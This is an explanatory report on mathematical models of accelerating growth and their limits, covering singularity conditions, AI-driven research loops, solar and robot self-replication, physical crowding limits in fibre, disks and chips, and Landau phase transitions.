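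The new fit is already poor. For a population of 8 billion, it predicts an increase of about 120 million people in the next year, which is 60% more than the real increase, an average of about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023. Bellina and colleagues consider the two figures close, but the gap should widen, since the growth rate in the equation rises while the real one falls.

### Ord's condition for a singularity

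If growth happens in rounds, infinity is much harder to reach than the smooth equations suggest. Suppose that successive rounds take times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and that A stands at A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on after each of them. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

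The proof considers each condition in turn. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite. If A never passes some level, it stays finite however many rounds finish. But if the sum is finite and A has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

It is not enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. It has to shrink fast enough:

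| Length of round n, in years | Rounds completed in ten years | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | never |
| 1/n | about 12,000 | never |
| 1/n² | no limit | 1.64 years |
| 1/2ⁿ | no limit | 1 year |

Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how long each round takes than on how much A grows in it. Adding 1 to A per round is enough if infinitely many rounds fit into a year, but no finite amount of growth per round is enough if every round takes at least a second.

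A shrinking doubling time does not show that a singularity is coming. Suppose each round of improvement takes six months, and the level of technology doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, then grows 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time halves each round, from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, but the level of technology is finite at every date. Forecasters therefore need to record the generation time, which is the length of each round, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report theirs.

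The theorem is about infinity, but most decisions depend on finite levels. Two of Ord's own examples show that a process with no singularity can grow far more within 100 years than one that has a singularity. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two years, to a number with more than 600 digits, yet this process never has a singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity after about 100.6 years, but at year 100 A has reached only a little over 500.

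### Solomonoff's doublings and a minimum generation time

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple route to a singularity in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles in 24 months and that AI systems running on these computers do all the research needed for the next doubling. They now work twice as fast, so it takes 12 months. The one after that takes 6 months, then 3, and so on. The total is

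24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not rise exponentially from one generation to the next. It is enough if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. These are the cases 1/n² and 1/n in the table above.

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which was not true of Moore's law. It also assumes that nothing but research takes time. In practice someone has to build and test each new chip. Suppose this means that no doubling can take less than a month, or less than six months:

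| Months elapsed | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 60 | – | 262,144 | 64 |

With the one-month minimum, speed follows Solomonoff's schedule until it is 32 times the starting level, at 46.5 months. The next doubling would take three weeks on that schedule, but the minimum makes it take a month. Speed then doubles every month, so instead of reaching a singularity it grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year. Changing the minimum from one month to six reduces the level at month 60 by a factor of about 4,000. The three columns are identical for the first 42 months, so data from that period could not distinguish between the two minimums.

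Forecasters therefore have to estimate a minimum generation time from knowledge of the process, much as they do a ceiling. For AI research, Ord lists candidate loops that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, loops that take months, such as training a new model from scratch, and loops that take decades, such as inventing a new way to print chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones continue too.

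Ord expects growth driven by such loops to begin as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once rounds could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, then flatten as it neared a ceiling. This assumes that each round improves the system by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would eventually become linear.

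### Models of invention by combination

Some theories explain faster-than-exponential progress by the way people combine old inventions into new ones. Ten inventions can be combined in 1,023 ways, counting each one on its own, and twenty in more than a million. If people turn a fixed share of the possible combinations into new inventions in each period, the number of inventions M grows roughly as

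M(next) = M + s × 2^M

where s is that share. Written as a smooth equation, this has a singularity. Bellina and colleagues point out that the original version, which moves in steps, has none. It can be run past the date at which the smooth version becomes infinite.

The hyperbola from the beginning of the report, dA/dt = 0.1A², shows how large the difference is. The third column below updates A only once a year:

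| Year | Smooth growth | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 12 | – | 20 |
| 14 | – | 398 |
| 16 | – | 26 million |

The stepped version is finite in year 10 and in every later year, but it is hardly more believable, since it grows 66,000-fold between years 14 and 16. It still leaves out whatever will slow the growth. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that their models contain no outside limits and so cannot predict a slowdown. Forecasters therefore cannot use the date of the singularity to estimate when growth will slow.

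They also try the stepped method on a list of 27 milestones in the history of the universe, from the first stars to the internet. The smooth curve reaches a singularity in about 2058, while the stepped model puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065. They call the 2065 date purely speculative, and the 2045 date is not much more reliable. People who draw up such lists remember recent events best, so milestones seem to come faster closer to the present. A different list, of 20 turning points in biology and human history, gave a singularity in about 2016.

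Combining technologies need not lead to a singularity, even in a smooth equation. The US patent office assigns codes to the technologies that each patent combines, and the number of patents has risen exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes rose roughly linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, without a singularity. The outcome depends on whether, and how quickly, new combinations become ingredients for further ones.

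### Energy payback

Solar panels can supply the energy to make more solar panels. The energy payback time, P, is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. For modern panels it is roughly a year, depending on the sunshine and the factory.

Let E be the yearly output of a fleet of panels that is growing at rate r. Each year the fleet gains new panels with a yearly output of rE. Making them takes P times as much energy, or rPE, so the share of the fleet's output that goes into its own growth is

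share = rP

A fleet that grows by 30% a year has a continuous growth rate of r = ln 1.3 = 0.26. If its energy payback time is one year, it uses 26% of its output for growth and leaves 74% for other uses. If the payback time were four years, growth would take 105% of its output, which is more energy than the fleet produces.

A small fleet can still grow when rP, the share of its output needed to build new capacity, exceeds 100%, because other power stations can supply the difference. At that size, rP determines how much energy the fleet delivers to the rest of the economy, but does not strictly limit growth. Once the fleet is so large that other power stations can no longer make up the difference, rP cannot exceed 100%, so r cannot exceed 1/P and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69P.

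A delay between using the energy and switching on the panel makes the limit tighter. If the delay is T years, factories must already be building for the larger fleet of T years ahead, and the share rises to

share = rPe^(rT)

For the fleet growing by 30% a year, with a payback time of one year, a one-year delay raises the share from 26% to 34%. A five-year delay, more typical of a large power station than a solar panel, would raise it to 97%.

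Setting the share to 100% gives the fastest possible growth, if the fleet uses all its output to reproduce:

| Payback time | Shortest doubling time, no delay | Shortest doubling time, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.3 months | 14.7 months |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.5 months | 1.0 month | 5.2 months |

Cutting the payback time to an eighth cuts the doubling time to an eighth if there is no delay, but only to about a third if there is a one-year delay. Better panels raise the growth in each round but do not shorten the rounds, which is the distinction Ord draws. Ord also shows that an equation with this kind of fixed delay cannot have a singularity.

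### Robots that build robots

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how fast robots could multiply if they did all the work of making more robots and the factories and machines they need. Here, the payback time is the time equipment takes to produce its own value in new equipment.

In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, so its payback time was about 2.1 years. If all that output had gone into more factories, and each had taken a year to build, manufacturing capacity could have doubled in two years. If better management by AI got two to four times as much out of the same equipment, the doubling time would fall to 10 to 15 months.

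This calculation is optimistic in some ways. It leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, which would have to grow too, and it counts human workers as free when robots would have to replace them. It also assumes that nobody buys anything except factories. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took about six years. A fully automated industry using today's machines therefore seems able to double in one to a few years, but not in a few weeks.

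Could the doubling time then shrink, as in Solomonoff's example? Industries do get cheaper with experience. Costs have typically halved after somewhere between one and ten doublings of production. Suppose that robots halve in cost after every three doublings, that the doubling time falls in proportion, and that the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take half a year each, then a quarter of a year, and the total is

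3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

which is another singularity. The weak step is the assumption that cheaper means faster. A factory that costs half as much may still take a year to build, and the energy payback table shows how much a fixed delay slows the process even as costs collapse.

Living things show that much shorter generations are physically possible. In good conditions, a population of rats can double in about six weeks and a population of fruit flies in days, using common materials and no factories. Whether machines could ever do the same is unknown. Rats can reproduce without making computer chips, but robots would have to reproduce every part of the industry that makes them, including chip production.

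The growth rate also determines how soon a technology reaches a ceiling. If robots used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them. Starting from 100,000 robots, reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. That would take 30 years at one doubling a year, or three and a half years at the rats' doubling time of six weeks.

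## What changes when information is packed more densely

Unlike a herd of animals or a fleet of robots, which takes up more space as it grows, information technology has mostly grown by fitting more into the same space: more bits on a disk, more data through a fibre, more transistors on a chip. This kind of growth can slow long before the space runs out, because things packed closely together affect one another. An equation for well-separated things leaves out these effects.

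### Finding the first neglected term

Ten components in a fixed space form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times as many components create 110 times as many pairs that could interfere. An effect between neighbours can be too weak to notice in one generation of a product and serious a few generations later, even though the physics is the same.

Suppose that the effect in the equation grows with density as A^p, and a neglected effect grows as A^q, with q larger than p. If the neglected effect is now a fraction f of the other, the two become equal once density has risen by a factor of

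(1/f)^(1/(q − p))

For a neglected effect that is now 1% of the leading one, this gives:

| q − p | Rise in density before the effects are equal | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 2 | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.6-fold | 2.2 |

The logistic equation belongs in the top row, since its crowding term grows as A² and its growth term as A.

To use this, a forecaster lists the effects left out of the equation, works out how each grows with density, and measures its current size. The largest neglected effect today may not be the first to matter. An effect that is 0.1% of the modelled term, with q − p = 3, equals that term after a tenfold rise in density, while one that is 1% with q − p = 1 needs a hundredfold rise. If an effect is too small to measure in current products, engineers can build something denser in the laboratory and look for it there.

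### The power limit in optical fibre

An optical fibre carries data as light through a strand of glass. Claude Shannon's formula of 1948 gives the most data that a channel can carry without error:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

Here W is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies in use), P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. In this formula, a stronger signal always carries more data. Once P is well above N, each doubling of P adds one bit per second for every hertz of bandwidth.

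The formula in this form assumes that the signal does not alter the material it passes through. Glass breaks this assumption slightly, because the speed of light in it depends on how bright the light is. A fibre carries many signals at once, each at its own wavelength, and each disturbs the others. Mitra and Stark, in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications*, treat this disturbance as extra noise. It arises from three signal waves mixing, so its power grows as the cube of the signal's. The ratio of signal to noise becomes

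P/(N + ηP³)

where η (eta) measures how strongly the fibre mixes the signals. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

P = (N/2η)^(1/3)

At this power the neglected extra noise is half as large as the ordinary noise. The two are equal at a power only 26% higher, so setting them equal gives nearly the right answer without calculus.

The next table takes a fibre in which the ratio peaks at 100. The last two columns give bits per second per hertz:

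| Power relative to the best power | Shannon's formula without the extra noise | With the extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 2.0 |

An engineer who tested the fibre only up to half the best power would find the simple formula almost exactly right. At ten times the best power, however, the fibre carries less data than at one tenth of the best power.

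Better glass helps only a little, because of the cube root. Engineers would have to reduce η eightfold to double the best power, and that would add just one bit per second per hertz. Hollow-core fibres, which guide light mainly through gas or a vacuum, reduce the mixing far more. *System-Level Limits of Higher-Order QAM in Hollow-Core Fiber Systems* (2026) uses the same formula for the best power in these fibres, but adds another kind of noise, which grows in proportion to the signal. This noise lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio without changing the power at which it occurs. On its own it would make the ratio level off as power rose, but not fall, because the ratio falls only when noise grows faster than the signal.

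Mitra and Stark put the usable bandwidth of ordinary fibre at about 50 terahertz (THz), because glass absorbs or scatters too much light at other wavelengths. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the fibre can carry 330 terabits per second. Sending separate data in each of light's two polarisations doubles this to 660.

Computers can partly undo the disturbance that causes the nonlinear peak, because much of it follows known laws. Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015), in *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, note that experiments had already shown that the peak is not a fundamental limit. But they still found a practical upper bound of about 1,000 terabits per second for ordinary fibre, which depends on how much power the glass can withstand and how good the transmitters and receivers are. Beyond that, extra power adds almost nothing. *Upper Bound on the Capacity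 of the Nonlinear Schrödinger Channel* (2015) proves, for a standard model of fibre, that no use of the nonlinearity can raise capacity above Shannon's original formula. The capacity at very high power was still unknown in 2015.

The latest gain in record fibre data rates came entirely from the bandwidth part of the formula. NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports that the Japanese research institute and its partners sent 450 terabits per second through 39 kilometres of fibre already installed in London, using 42.4 THz of bandwidth. The 2024 record was 402 terabits per second, using 37.5 THz. Dividing the data rate by the bandwidth gives 10.7 bits per second per hertz in 2024 and 10.6 in 2026, so each hertz carried no more data than before.

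That cannot continue for long, since 42.4 THz is 85% of Mitra and Stark's 50 THz. Filling the rest at the same efficiency would bring the total to about 530 terabits per second. Commercial systems use about 10 THz, so they have more room to grow.

Engineers can also put more light paths inside one fibre. ISPreview (2025) describes a 19-core fibre that carried 1,020 terabits per second over 1,808 kilometres, and NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023) reports more than twenty times that rate in a single fibre. These fibres get around the limit on each path by adding paths, so they do not help owners of fibre already in the ground.

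### Heat and the hard disk

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Heat constantly jostles the grains, and occasionally it reverses one. The average time before that happens is about

τ = τ₀e^(K_uV/k_BT)

where V is the volume of the grain, K_u is the magnetic energy per unit of volume that holds it in place, and k_BT is the typical energy of heat at temperature T. The constant τ₀ is about a nanosecond. With an exponent of 40, a grain keeps its direction for about seven years. With an exponent of 30, it does so for about three hours. Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording*, say that real disks need an exponent of at least 60, to leave a margin for stray magnetic fields and other disturbances.

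For decades engineers made disks denser by shrinking everything in proportion. Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, explain what this did to the grains. Halving every dimension fits four times as many bits into the same area, but reduces the volume of each grain to an eighth. Engineers could not simply leave the grains large, because a bit made of fewer grains gives a noisier signal. If a disk starts with an exponent of 60 and its materials stay the same, the formula gives:

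| Density relative to the start | Exponent | Average time before a grain reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 1.1 | 52 | 1.2 million years |
| 1.2 | 46 | 2,100 years |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.8 days |
| 2 | 21 | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2 millionths of a second |

If density doubled every year, the time a disk can hold its data would fall from geological timescales to seconds in a single year. This happens because the magnetic energy that protects the data from heat shrinks while the heat stays the same. Similarly, the term 1 − M² in the Prandtl–Glauert rule shrinks as the Mach number M approaches 1, the speed of sound.

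In the mid-1990s, Stanley Charap of Carnegie Mellon University calculated that data would begin to decay at about 40 gigabits per square inch. Disks now hold about fifty times as much per square inch because engineers stopped shrinking everything in proportion. For example, they made the bits squarer. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) gives bit dimensions of 803 by 80 nanometres at 10 gigabits per square inch and 51 by 13 nanometres at 1,000, so the long side shrank 16-fold while the short side shrank only sixfold.

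They also turned the magnetisation upright, perpendicular to the disk's surface. IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* credits Charap's colleagues with showing that this could raise the thermal limit almost tenfold. Upright bits work in a thicker magnetic layer, so each grain can have more volume without covering more of the surface.

A harder magnetic material would keep smaller grains stable, but they would be harder for the disk's write head to reverse. Richter and colleagues describe this as a "trilemma" between a clear signal, stable data and a writable disk.

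Thompson and Best foresaw a slowdown in 2000, when storage density was growing by 60% a year. They expected trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten, after which growth would slow but not stop. They admitted that earlier predictions of a limit had been "dismal failures". The highest predicted limit was 130 megabits per square inch, and the best disks of 2000 reached nearly a hundred times that density. Their own forecast, based on the energy of a magnetic grain, did better than the earlier ones, which had relied on engineering difficulties that people later solved.

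Growth first accelerated. The rates up to the 1990s below come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, the peak rate from Grochowski (2003), and the latest from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*:

| Period | Growth in density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1971 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1971 to about 1991 | 25% | 3.1 years |
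| 1990s | 60% | 1.5 years |
| About 2003 | 100% | 1 year |
| 2012 to 2025 | 8.5% | 8.5 years |

Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the trend after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate, when progress was close to its fastest. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) gives a projection by Kryder and Chang Soo Kim that, if the pace at the time continued to 2020, a small two-disk drive would hold more than 14 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40. Even in 2025, 14 TB of disk storage cost about $210, based on Lauhoff and Shahidi's average of about $15 per terabyte.

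A later forecast failed even though the forecasters knew about the thermal limit. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry plan to increase density by 30% a year, to 10,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025. Disks reached only about 2,130. The plan depended on new recording methods that arrived much later than the industry expected.

The main one was heat-assisted magnetic recording. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, the drive heats a spot on the disk to more than 400 °C just before writing. The hot grains are easier to reverse, so engineers can use a material that holds its magnetic direction much more firmly once it cools. Seagate has shipped such drives in quantity only since early 2025, after more than 25 years of work, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026).

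Bassani (2026) announced in *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* that Seagate's largest model held 44 TB by March 2026. So far the technology has kept capacity growing, but not at the old pace. Trantham's roadmap for Seagate projects drives of 80 TB or more by 2033. Reaching 80 TB by then would take growth of about 9% a year, hardly more than the rate since 2012.

Seagate may do better than its roadmap. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that its chief executive told investors in October that the move from 4 to 5 TB per disk was going better than expected, and that 6 TB would follow fairly soon. If each of those steps took a year, density would grow by 20 to 25% a year. But two steps are little evidence of a trend, and Seagate has a reason to sound optimistic.

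Heating also has a neglected effect, which is that it can leave a grain pointing the wrong way at the moment of writing. Richter and colleagues show that this almost never happens in ordinary recording but becomes common as the grains get smaller and the drive relies more on heating. Even with one grain per bit, they calculate an upper bound of 20,000 gigabits per square inch, a little over nine times the density of 2025. Disks would reach that limit in about 27 years if density grew 8.5% a year, but in less than five at the 1990s rate of 60%.

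### Why clock speeds stalled

A computer chip also has to cope with heat, which it produces itself. Each time a transistor switches, it uses a little energy, and its power consumption is roughly

power = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together.

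Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 of their previous values. Its capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of its voltage falls to 0.49, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. Switching power is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it falls to about 0.49. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49. Twice as many transistors fit into the same space, each runs 40% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat per square centimetre than before.

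This rule, called Dennard scaling, depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink. That became impossible because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a threshold voltage, and designers have to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage or the switch becomes slow. But some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through even when the switch is off. At room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for each reduction of at least 0.06 volts in the threshold, and typically 0.08 to 0.1 volts in real transistors. At 0.1 volts per tenfold increase, lowering the threshold by 0.3 volts raises leakage a thousandfold.

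As on the hard disk, the exponent is an energy barrier divided by the energy of heat, and shrinking the device does not make the heat any smaller. Leakage was negligible when chips ran at 5 volts. By the mid-2000s they ran at a little over 1 volt and leakage consumed a substantial share of their power. (Electrons were also passing straight through the thinnest insulating layers.) Designers therefore almost stopped lowering the voltage. The next table shows how heat per unit of area changes with each further 0.7-fold shrink, ignoring leakage itself:

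| Number of shrinks | Voltage falls, speed rises | Voltage fixed, speed rises | Voltage fixed, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |

Designers could not accept a 16-fold rise in heat. Intel's fastest Pentium 4, released in 2004, already gave off about 100 watts from a piece of silicon roughly a centimetre across. Even with speed fixed, heat would rise by 40% each time transistors shrank, so designers also had to save power in other ways and leave parts of the chip idle.

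Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose from 5 megahertz in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in that Pentium 4, doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 600 gigahertz 20 years later, in 2024, but the fastest desktop processor Intel released that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

Transistor counts kept rising, helped by the growing research effort behind Moore's law. The Pentium 4 had 125 million or more, depending on the version, while Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 had 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Designers used the extra transistors to build many processing units that work side by side, which speeds up only programs whose work can be divided among them.

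For decades before 2004, a forecaster could have accurately predicted clock speed from transistor counts, or the reverse. The two rose together only because both followed from shrinking transistors at constant power density. When a forecast predicts one quantity from another, the forecaster also needs to check whether the link between them will hold.

### Crowded scientific fields

Knowledge could also become crowded. The number of papers published each year in most scientific disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years, according to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay on how this growth has affected the field. The essay responds to Johan Chu and James Evans's study *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021).

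Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. When a field was larger, its list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. New papers were also less likely to displace the work they built on, so that later authors cited the new paper but not its predecessors.

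Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%.

Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Suppose every researcher reads 100 new papers a year, chosen at random. The chance that a colleague has read any given paper on your list is one in ten in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but one in a thousand in a field that publishes 100,000. Authors still have as many readers on average, but few of those readers can discuss a given paper with a colleague, so they fall back on the older papers that everyone knows.

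Other explanations fit some of the same results. Fields usually grow as they age, and in an old field the easy discoveries may already be gone, however many papers it publishes. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* names larger research teams and increased bureaucracy in science as changes that could also affect how fields develop. Researchers may also cite a famous paper out of habit, to label a topic, while taking their ideas from newer work.

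Part of the stability may be statistical. If the leading papers in a small field each receive about 25 citations a year, chance moves each total by about 5, or 20%, and the order keeps changing. In a field a hundred times larger, they might each receive 2,500, and chance would move each total by only about 50, or 2%. The ranking would be steadier even if researchers chose what to cite in the same way. This cannot explain why the top 1% received a larger share in electrical engineering.

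The comparison with fibres and disks is therefore loose. Mitra and Stark derived the cube in ηP³ from the physics of glass, but nobody has derived an exponent for crowding in science. Engineers can also raise the power in one fibre while holding everything else fixed, whereas nobody has doubled the size of a field as an experiment. Chu and Evans found an association between field size and turnover, but this doesn't establish a size beyond which another paper reduces the total amount discovered. Researchers can also leave a crowded field to start a smaller one, while the magnetic grains on a disk are fixed in place.

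## First-order and second-order phase transitions

Crowding effects grow gradually, so engineers can often measure them while they are still small. Some systems change much more abruptly. In a phase transition, many interacting parts settle into a different collective state when some condition passes a threshold.

Water in an open pan, for example, boils at 100 °C, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the liquid. Liquid water expands by 3.4% between 20 and 90 °C, so a forecaster who extended this trend to 110 °C would expect only another 1 or 2%. More measurements below 100 °C would make the rule for the liquid more exact, but the volume of steam follows the gas law instead.

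### Order and control parameters

The control parameter is the condition, such as temperature, whose gradual change causes the transition. The order parameter is the quantity that shows which phase the system is in.

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks the atoms out of line. The order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how well the atoms line up on average. It is zero above 770 °C. As the iron cools below that temperature, the magnetisation within each small region grows continuously from zero, which makes this a second-order transition.

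The same substance can undergo both kinds of transition. Boiling is first-order, because the density jumps. Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, use the difference in density between liquid and gas as the order parameter. For water, this difference shrinks as the pressure rises and reaches zero at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres, where the transition is second-order.

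A first-order transition also absorbs or releases heat. Boiling away a litre of water takes more than five times as much energy as heating it from 0 to 100 °C. The temperature stays at 100 °C while the water boils, so someone watching only the thermometer would wrongly conclude that the stove was no longer supplying heat.

### Landau's equation for a second-order transition

In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau found a simple way to derive how a system behaves near a transition. At a fixed temperature, a system tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, which is its energy minus temperature times entropy (a measure of disorder). Lining up the atoms in iron lowers both the energy and the entropy. Entropy has a larger effect on free energy at high temperatures, so hot iron is disordered.

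Landau wrote the free energy F as a sum of powers of the order parameter m. Near the transition m is small, so a few terms are enough. Iron magnetised upwards has the same free energy as iron magnetised downwards, which rules out odd powers of m. The simplest equation left is

F = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

where T_c is the critical temperature, a and b are positive constants, and F is zero in the disordered state.

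Above T_c both terms are positive, so F is lowest at m = 0. Below T_c the first term is negative, so F falls as m moves away from zero, until the m⁴ term outgrows it and F rises again. At the lowest point the slope of F is zero:

2a(T − T_c)m + 4bm³ = 0

Dividing by 2m and rearranging gives

m = √(a(T_c − T)/2b)

The magnetisation grows from zero as the square root of the temperature's distance below T_c. It does not jump at T_c, but its slope there is infinite.

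The response to a small push also follows from this equation. A weak magnetic field h adds a term −hm to the free energy. Above T_c, m is then so small that the m⁴ term is negligible, and setting the slope to zero gives m = h/(2a(T − T_c)). Each time the distance to T_c halves, the same field produces twice as much magnetisation. Below T_c, a similar calculation gives an extra magnetisation of h/(4a(T_c − T)). With a = 1 and b = 1/2:

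| Temperature | m without a field | Extra m per unit of weak field |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees above T_c | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 degree above | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 degrees above | 0 | 5 |
| T_c | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 degrees below | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| 1 degree below | 1 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who recorded only the magnetisation as the iron cooled would read zero all the way down to T_c. But the iron's response to a weak field rises a hundredfold between 10 degrees and 0.1 degrees above T_c. Random fluctuations also grow, and the system takes longer to recover from them. A second-order transition therefore gives warning signals to a forecaster who measures these quantities as well as the magnetisation.

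*Phase Transitions As Global Optimization* explains that in Landau's equation, the free energy of any given state changes smoothly with temperature, and only the position of the lowest point changes sharply.

### Fluctuations near the critical point

Landau's equation describes the whole magnet by a single average. This works poorly close to T_c, where patches of aligned atoms keep forming and dissolving. According to the theory itself, the patches become ten times wider when the temperature gets a hundred times closer to T_c. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) explains that these fluctuations must make the theory unreliable within some range of temperatures around T_c. The theory would hold at the critical point only if space had at least four dimensions.

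Measurements on three-dimensional magnets and fluids show that m grows roughly as the cube root of the distance from T_c, rather than the square root given by Landau's equation. Getting a hundred times closer to T_c reduces m by a factor of about five instead of ten. Around 1970, more than thirty years after Landau's paper, Kenneth Wilson worked out how to include fluctuations of every size.

A forecaster can see a second-order transition coming and still get its date or steepness wrong, because the simple equation is least accurate near the threshold. The equation works better when each part interacts with many others, since their fluctuations then tend to average out.

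### Landau's equation for a first-order transition

Changing the sign of one term produces a jump. Hohenberg and Krekhov give the equation in this form, though they do not solve it:

F = a(T − T₀)m² − bm⁴ + cm⁶

Here a, b and c are positive. The −bm⁴ term makes order reinforce itself once it is strong enough. The cm⁶ term stops m from growing without limit.

Above T₀ the m² term is positive, so F rises as m leaves zero. It may then fall because of the m⁴ term and finally rise again because of the m⁶ term. This produces two valleys (counting only positive m), a disordered one at m = 0 and an ordered one at some larger m, with a hill between them. The transition temperature is the one at which the two valleys are equally deep. F is zero at the bottom of the disordered valley, so it must also be zero at the bottom of the ordered one. Dividing F by m² turns this condition into

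a(T − T₀) − bm² + cm⁴ = 0

The slope must also be zero there. Dividing the slope by 2m gives

a(T − T₀) − 2bm² + 3cm⁴ = 0

Subtracting the first of these equations from the second leaves 2cm⁴ = bm², so

m = √(b/2c)

Putting this value back into the first equation gives

a(T − T₀) = b²/4c

At this temperature the state with the lowest free energy switches from m = 0 to m = √(b/2c), without passing through the values between them. The next table takes a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, so that the transition comes at T − T₀ = 1 and the jump is to m = 1:

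| T − T₀ | m in the ordered state | F in the ordered state | Height of the hill, seen from m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no ordered state | – | – |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | −0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1.15 | −1.19 | 0 |

The disordered state gives little warning of the transition. Its response to a weak push is 1/(2a(T − T₀)), as before but with T₀ in place of T_c. The response rises from 0.42 at T − T₀ = 1.2 to 0.5 at the transition. It becomes infinite only at T₀, which is below the transition temperature, where the ordered state already has the lower free energy.

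### Delay, seeds and irreversibility

At the transition temperature of a first-order transition, a free-energy barrier still separates the disordered and ordered states, so a system may stay disordered after the ordered state has become more stable. *Fluctuation effects in metastable states near first order phase transitions* (2015) describes how changing a control parameter can make a stable phase metastable (able to last, but no longer the most stable) and eventually unstable.

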